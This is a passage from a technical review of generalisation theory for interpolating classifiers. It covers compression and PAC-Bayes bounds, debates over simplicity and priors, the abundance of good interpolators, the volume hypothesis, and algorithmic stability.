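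The lower limit of about 0.22 mentioned earlier, which Nagarajan and Kolter proved for $\delta<1/12$, applies to this family of bounds. A shorter argument improves it. By Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)\ge2(a-b)^2$, so the randomised predictor's error rates on $S'$ and on new data differ by at most $\sqrt{\eta/2}$. The right-hand side of the bound is therefore at least $L_{S'}(h)-L(h)$, which is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

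The other method, used by Neyshabur and colleagues, relies on margins. They chose $Q_h$ so that the noise hardly ever moves an output by more than $\gamma/2$, and counted any margin below $\gamma/2$ as an error. In the simplest case, the noise never moves an output by more than $\gamma/2$. The randomised classifier then errs on all of $S'$, but on new inputs it errs only where the original margin is below $\gamma$. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs have such margins, $\eta$ must be at least $\mathrm{kl}(1\|\varepsilon)=\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which is 4.6 for $\varepsilon=1\%$. Nagarajan and Kolter proved the weaker result that the bound is at least about $1-3.5\varepsilon$, which is still nearly vacuous.

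They suspect that every other method is also two-sided in this way, but they don't prove it. Their proof doesn't cover guarantees for the randomised or compressed network itself. It also doesn't cover the surrogate method of Negrea and colleagues, which compares the two predictors only on the actual training set.

### Does compression account for benign overfitting?

Wilson argues that no new theory was needed to explain why networks that can fit random labels generalise on real data. In his view, a good learner combines a very flexible hypothesis class with a preference for simple solutions, which he calls a soft inductive bias. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that doubles with each power of $x$. It fits simple data with the low powers and uses the high powers only when the low ones are not enough, which lets it fit pure noise too.

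The weighted-class bound makes this idea precise. A Rademacher bound is large whenever the class can fit noise, but the weighted bound depends on the description length of the model that training found. It can therefore be small for a network trained on real labels and vacuous for the same network trained on random ones. Zhang and colleagues had proposed testing any explanation of generalisation by whether it distinguishes these two cases, and Dziugaite and Roy's bounds do.

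But the linear example, whose weights store the training noise, shows that a classifier can generalise well without having a short description. Suppose someone who knows the distribution lists classifiers in advance, with very finely rounded weights, and the list contains the learned classifier for most training sets. For each of those training sets, some classifier on the list misclassifies the entire corresponding bad dataset. The bad dataset has the same distribution as an ordinary sample, and each classifier has a probability of only about $10^{-4400}$ of misclassifying an entire ordinary sample. The list must therefore contain around $10^{4400}$ classifiers, so most of them need at least about 14,600 bits to describe.

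With 1,000 training examples, guaranteeing an error of at most 50% allows only about 720 bits. At 14,600 bits, the general bound is about 2.2 and the zero-error bound is about 10, although the true test error is 0.004%. Every prior gives a vacuous bound here for most training sets, although Wilson is right that a mismatched prior only loosens the bound.

If we set the noise weights to zero, only the ten signal weights need to be encoded. At 8 bits each they take 80 bits, and for $\delta=0.05$ the bound with zero training error is about 6%. Like parameter counting, this doesn't explain why the noise weights are harmless.

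Noisy labels cause a similar problem. If 10% of binary labels are flipped at random, any classifier that fits every label must store which ones were flipped, and this takes at least 0.47 bits per example on average. The zero-error bound then typically stays above about 0.33 however large the training set is, while the lowest achievable test error is 0.1. The bound can be non-vacuous, but it can't show that the classifier is nearly optimal. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, because Wilson uses "benign overfitting" mainly for models that are able to fit noise but generalise on structured data, while Bartlett, Long and colleagues used it for models that have fitted noisy labels.

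The results for language models don't show whether real networks resemble the linear example. Qiu and colleagues' student model performs almost as well as its teacher on real text, but in the linear example the classifier without noise weights also agrees with the original on almost every new input. A compressed version can therefore perform well even when the original has stored a great deal of irrelevant detail.

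We can still bound the original classifier's error by adding the compressed version's error to the fraction of new inputs on which the two disagree. Estimating this fraction requires fresh inputs but not their labels. *Bound to Disagree* also bounds a network's error using a surrogate whose error can be certified. This method can certify that memorised noise is harmless on new data, but it relies on held-out inputs, which Nagarajan excluded from an explanation of generalisation.

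### Simplicity and the choice of prior

Even where compression bounds work, they don't explain why networks that fit real data should have short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that recent explanations use the word "simplicity" to cover this gap. Classical theorems connect generalisation to the capacity of a whole class of models, and a class can have low capacity even if every model in it is complicated. The new explanations appeal to the simplicity of individual models, but the same model can have a short description in one language and a long description in another.

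Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that the PAC-Bayes compression bounds are non-vacuous and apply to individual models. But the bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions under the chosen prior. Lotfi and colleagues justify this condition by pointing to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets, which Sterkenburg and colleagues regard as a substantive assumption about the world.

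This criticism applies more to the explanation than to the guarantee. Once someone has fixed a code, trained a network and found a short description of it in that code, the bound holds whether or not the world is simple in general. The assumption that the world is simple is needed to predict, before training, that a short description will exist.

Wilson answers the problem of language by pointing out that a program can translate descriptions from one language into another. He estimates that such a translator is at most a few kilobytes, which is negligible compared with datasets of many terabytes. Its size matters more for a dataset as small as MNIST, where the whole description must fit in 5.4 kilobytes to give a guarantee of 50%.

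Ebtekar and colleagues agree that the preference must come from outside the data, and they show that the standard bounds do not supply it. Suppose an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 takes the values 4, 8 and 11 at the inputs 4, 8 and 11. The function $x$ fits these observations, and so does

$$x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)\pmod{19}.$$

The two functions predict 0 and 9 respectively for the input 0. Most people would choose the first, but each belongs to a class of 361 functions, so a bound based on the size of the class doesn't distinguish between them. The same is true of PAC-Bayes bounds, because $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ doesn't change if we apply the same reversible transformation to every hypothesis in both the prior and the posterior.

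Past experience can't fully justify a preference either, because learning which preference to use from past problems is also a learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore replace absolute simplicity with accessibility, the length of the shortest program for a predictor given all information already available. In a weighted-class bound, this corresponds to a code that can refer to anything that existed before the training sample, such as a model trained on other data.

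Their theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that averages the predictions of all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. Its total logarithmic loss exceeds any rival's by at most a constant plus the information about the data that the rival's code contains beyond what is already available. They argue that no realistic method can create such information, so none can do much better than Solomonoff induction. But Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and the evidence that modern networks approximate it is preliminary. The theorem also only compares predictors, so it does not bound the test error of any particular network.

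## Typical interpolators and stable algorithms

PAC-Bayes and compression bounds allow a larger generalisation gap for some hypotheses than for others, but they still have to hold for every hypothesis at once. If classifiers that generalise badly are rare enough among those that fit the data, an algorithm may never return one, and a bound that covers the worst of them is stricter than necessary.

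### How rare bad interpolators can be

Suppose a network has a billion weight settings that make no errors and a trillion that misclassify 90% of inputs, with errors that are independent between settings. A bad setting fits ten training examples with probability $10^{-10}$, so about 100 of the trillion fit all ten. A randomly chosen interpolator is therefore bad with probability of about one in ten million. The worst interpolator still has a test error of 90%, so even a one-sided uniform bound restricted to interpolators must be at least 0.9. After 15 examples, probably no bad setting would still fit the data, but richer classes contain so many that some fit much larger training sets.

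Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020), in *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, measured this share on real images. They trained linear classifiers to separate the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels each, by drawing 10,000 weight vectors uniformly from those that fit 350 training images. Nearly all had a test accuracy of at least 95%. On a harder task, telling shirts from trousers in Fashion-MNIST, about 60% reached 95% and nearly all reached 92%. They also constructed bad interpolators by adding misleading examples to the training set. These classifiers still fitted every original training image but misclassified almost all other images.

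They conjectured that as models and datasets grow in proportion, nearly all interpolators have the same test error. They proved this only for data in which every pair of examples, after multiplication by their labels, has the same positive correlation $\rho$. For such data, the typical error is about $(1-\rho)/(n\rho)$ when $n\rho$ is large.

### Nearly all alike, and nearly all poor

In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) confirmed the conjecture for linear classifiers under two data models. In the first, the two classes are Gaussian clouds with variance 1 in every direction, centred at opposite points a distance $\sqrt\lambda$ from the origin. In the second, the inputs come from a single Gaussian cloud, and a label of $+1$ becomes more likely the further an input lies along a signal direction. The signal strength $\lambda$ stays fixed while $n$ and the dimension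 $d$ grow, with $n/d$ close to a constant $\alpha$. Their result requires $\alpha$ to be below a threshold that depends on $\lambda$, but they don't give the threshold explicitly.

The test error depends only on the signal weight $a$, the component of a unit weight vector along the signal direction. Chen and El Alaoui prove a large-deviation principle, which says how quickly the share of interpolators with an unusual signal weight shrinks. For any interval $I$ of signal weights, apart from values near $\pm1$,

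$$\frac1d\ln\big(\text{share of interpolators with } a\in I\big)\to -r(I),$$

where $r(I)\ge0$ does not depend on the particular sample. It is zero only if $I$ contains or borders on a single value $a_\star$. All but an exponentially small fraction of interpolators therefore have a signal weight near $a_\star$, and nearly the same test error.

The typical interpolator's signal weight is at most proportional to $n/d$, so when $n/d$ is small it does little better than guessing. A rough calculation for the two-cloud model shows why. In $d$ dimensions, the density of unit vectors with signal weight $a$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-da^2/2}$, so nearly all unit vectors are almost perpendicular to the signal. A vector with signal weight $a$ fits the data with probability about $\Phi(\sqrt\lambda\,a)^n$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, and this probability increases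 with $a$. The typical signal weight is the value of $a$ that maximises the product of the density and this probability. When $n/d$ is small, the density has the larger effect on the product, so the typical signal weight is small.

With $\lambda=1$ and $n/d=0.1$, the typical signal weight is about 0.07 and the test error is about 47%. The best possible learning method would have about 38% error on the same data, and knowing the signal direction would lower that to 16%. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, gradient descent and a convex optimisation method both came closer to the signal direction than a typical interpolator, for every tested $n/d$ up to 1.

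The same calculation applies to Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example with 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates. A typical interpolator has a signal weight of about 0.008 and a test error of about 46%, while the classifier that gradient descent learns has a signal weight of 0.33 and a test error of 0.004%. Fewer than one in $10^{25{,}000}$ interpolators have a signal weight that large, so gradient descent succeeds here only because its implicit bias leads it to one of these rare interpolators.

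This doesn't contradict the MNIST measurements. The digits 0 and 1 are easy to tell apart, and with 350 images in 784 dimensions, $n/d$ is about 0.45. Chen and El Alaoui point out that Theisen and colleagues' theoretical analysis tacitly requires the separation between classes to grow with the dimension. At a fixed separation, $\rho$ is about $\lambda/d$, so $n\rho$ stays near $\alpha\lambda$ rather than becoming large. Whether good interpolators are abundant therefore depends on signal strength and the amount of data.

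### Networks with random weights

For neural networks, the corresponding procedure is guess-and-check, which draws random weights until the network fits the training set. According to the volume hypothesis, networks found this way generalise about as well as trained ones, because weights that generalise well fill most of the region of weight space that fits the data.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that these networks generalise if a much narrower "teacher" network produces the labels without errors. Let $p$ be the probability that a random network computes exactly the same function as the teacher. Guess-and-check then needs at most about $1/p$ guesses. We can imagine drawing all of these before seeing the data, so they behave like a finite class of size $1/p$. The result has test error below $\varepsilon$ with probability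 at least $1-\delta$ if

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1/p)+3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The probability $p$ acts as a prior weight, and it can be surprisingly large because many weight settings compute the same function. If each hidden unit has a scaling factor, setting that factor to zero switches the unit off, whatever its other weights are. For a student network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and weights that take four possible values, and a teacher with ten hidden units, the theorem gives $\ln(1/p)\le4{,}176$. About 84,000 examples are then enough for $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, whereas a bound that counts every student network would require 2.9 million. With 200,000 examples, the share of interpolators with more than 5% error is below $10^{-420}$ for all but a similarly tiny fraction of training sets.

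Nobody knows whether such teachers exist for real tasks. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound could account for a 25% error on ImageNet with the standard ResNet50 network only if a teacher with about 159,000 parameters labelled the images perfectly. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) also assumes a teacher. In its experiments, the test losses of 1,000 sampled deep linear networks (networks without activation functions) that nearly interpolated the training data were consistent with the predicted sample size.

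Experiments on the volume hypothesis have given conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that guess-and-check matched SGD on very small datasets. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein attributed this match to details of initialisation and loss normalisation. They found that SGD did better and that greater width helped SGD but not guess-and-check. Their experiments used at most 32 training examples, because the number of guesses needed rises steeply with $n$.

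Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 examples by using an algorithm from statistical physics. The algorithm estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, without finding them by guessing. Their networks had weights of $\pm1$. The table gives test accuracies for the smallest network, which had about 76,000 weights.

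| Training examples | MNIST, typical interpolator (%) | MNIST, gradient descent (%) | Fashion-MNIST, typical interpolator (%) | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally diminishes with more data, which would reconcile the earlier experiments. On MNIST, the difference in accuracy shrinks from 30 to 13.5 percentage points, but the ratio of the two error rates rises from 1.7 to 2.2, so the gap shrinks partly because both methods approach 100% accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4, which better supports their conclusion.

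In some cases random sampling provably fails. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies the recovery of a low-rank matrix from a few linear measurements, using a product of weight matrices as the model. As the width grows, the product of random matrices increasingly resembles a matrix of independent Gaussian entries. Fitting the measurements then gives no information about the unmeasured directions, and guess-and-check does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. For two-layer linear models with suitable measurements, an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent from a small starting point succeeds. Increasing the depth, unlike increasing the width, helps guess-and-check. A long product of random matrices is nearly of rank one, so if the true matrix has rank one, almost every fit generalises well.

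None of these theorems covers a network trained by SGD, because SGD doesn't sample uniformly from the interpolators. Buzaglo and colleagues observe that when bad interpolators are exponentially rare, an algorithm that generalises badly must be strongly biased towards them. This makes bad generalisation seem unlikely but doesn't rule it out, since the linear example shows that gradient descent can choose an interpolator from an exponentially small set.

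### Replacing one training example

Algorithmic stability concerns the algorithm itself and needs neither a hypothesis class nor a distribution over weights. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example changes its predictions little. Let $S^{(i)}$ be the training set with its $i$-th example $z_i$ replaced by a fresh draw, and write $\ell(h,z)$ for the loss of $h$ on an example $z$. Uniform stability with parameter $\beta$ requires

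$$|\ell(h_S,z)-\ell(h_{S^{(i)}},z)|\le\beta$$

for every training set, every replacement and every example $z$. Average stability considers only the loss on the example that was replaced, averaged over random samples:

$$\beta_{\text{avg}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[\ell(h_{S^{(i)}},z_i)-\ell(h_S,z_i)\big].$$

This average equals the expected generalisation gap. The classifier $h_{S^{(i)}}$ is not trained on $z_i$, and $S^{(i)}$ has the same distribution as $S$, so the expectation of $\ell(h_{S^{(i)}},z_i)$ is the expected test error. The second terms average to the expected training error. Uniform stability bounds every term in the sum by $\beta$, so the expected gap is at most $\beta$.

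Average stability equals the expected generalisation gap, so it is small whenever the expected gap is small, but this equality alone does not explain why the gap is small. For an interpolator, average stability is the probability that the classifier misclassifies an example left out of its training set. An explanation must show that this probability is small, using some property of the algorithm and the data.

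Uniform stability is a stronger requirement, and it conflicts with memorising labels. If one label in a training set with distinct inputs is flipped, an algorithm that always fits its data must change its prediction at that input. The zero-one loss then changes by 1, so $\beta$ must be 1. Average stability weighs such changes by how often they occur. For a learner that memorises noisy labels without harming its other predictions, it is roughly the fraction of wrong labels rather than 1.

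### Stability of the noise-memorising classifier

In the linear example with a million noise coordinates, replacing one training example leaves the signal weights unchanged and swaps one noise vector in the sum that forms the noise weights. The table shows how this changes the outputs, with signs chosen so that a correct prediction is positive.

| Input | Output before the replacement | Output after |
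|---|---|---|
| New input | 4 ± 1 | changes by about 0.05 |
| Replaced training input | 36 ± 1 | 4 ± 1 |
| Replaced training input with its noise negated | −28 ± 1 | 4 ± 1 |

Replacing one training example changes the prediction on a new input with a probability of about six in a million. On the replaced example, the output falls by 32, but the signal from the other 999 examples is still enough to classify it correctly in all but 0.004% of cases. Average stability therefore gives an expected gap of 0.004%, which is the correct value. Uniform stability gives $\beta=1$ because of the last row, where the replacement changes the prediction from wrong to right. The definition includes such inputs even though they almost never occur. The same inputs make every two-sided uniform convergence bound close to 1.

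An argument that adds examples one at a time also avoids a worst case over a class, but it gives a poor bound in the linear example. *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes* (Liang and Recht, 2021) bounds the error of minimum-norm interpolating classifiers by a constant times the norm of the solution divided by $n$. To derive such a bound, suppose that the classifier fits labels of $\pm1$ exactly and that all inputs have length at most $R$. Each time the current classifier gets the next example wrong, fitting that example adds at least $1/R^2$ to the squared norm. The number of mistakes is therefore at most $R^2$ times the final squared norm. In that example, $R^2$ is about 32 and the final squared norm is about $n/36$, so the bound allows mistakes on 89% of the examples.

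Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that gradient descent might be stable on real data because, when the gradients of many examples agree, no single example has much effect on the update. In their toy dataset with a shared feature, replacing a training example with the held-out one reduces the size of the output on the replaced example from 1 to 0.8, compared with a drop from 1 to 0 in the dataset without the shared feature. The algorithm is the same in both cases, so they conclude that any guarantee of stability must depend on the dataset. They also found that their measure of gradient agreement differs greatly between real and random datasets for several common image networks.

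### A stability certificate for interpolating systems

Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, tries to identify when stability can explain the success of interpolators. He compares two training runs that use the same random choices on datasets differing in one example. Let $\Delta_t$ measure the difference between the two predictors after $t$ steps, and suppose that

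$$\Delta_{t+1}\le a_t\Delta_t+b_t.$$

The factor $a_t$ describes how a step amplifies or shrinks the existing difference, and $b_t$ is the new difference that the step introduces. Applying the inequality repeatedly from $\Delta_0=0$ gives an upper limit on the final difference after $T$ steps, which Katende calls the certificate:

$$\text{Cert}_T=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1}a_k\Big)b_t.$$

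By the standard uniform stability argument, if the loss at every point changes by at most $C$ times the difference between the predictors, the expected generalisation gap is at most $C$ times the average certificate, taken for the worst replacement. By a second theorem, some interpolators have small excess error even though their certificates stay above a fixed positive constant with non-vanishing probability. The proof takes the existence of a suitable sensitive point from the literature on benign overfitting and doesn't construct one. The noise-negated input in the linear example is such a point, since the loss there changes by 1 and so the certificate must be at least $1/C$.

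A small certificate guarantees a small gap, but the gap can also be small when the certificate is large, because the certificate may be loose and the worst point may be irrelevant to the test error. The "boundary" in the title is therefore not a line that one could compute.

The experiments used linear regression with 256 examples and 512 dimensions. Making the step size of gradient descent eight times larger raised the certificate from 0.006 to 0.045, while the test error stayed at 0.060. Across all runs, larger certificates tended to accompany larger test errors, but much of the evidence for this trend comes from Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. Adam had a certificate of 28 and a test error of 0.22.

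These runs don't test the theory on benign interpolators. The reported errors imply that gradient descent and SGD stopped at a training error of about 0.065, although an exact fit was possible. Adam fitted the data almost exactly but generalised badly. Randomly permuting the training labels left the test error of gradient descent unchanged, which suggests the data had almost no signal to learn. Katende leaves deep networks to future work.

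Uniform stability can't give a useful bound on the zero-one loss of deep networks trained to zero error if the training algorithm fits whatever labels it receives, as the networks in the random-label experiments nearly always did. Such networks could still be stable on average, and they must be whenever the expected gap is small. Measurements of gradient agreement suggest how average stability could arise, but none of these works proves that a deep network trained in practice has it.
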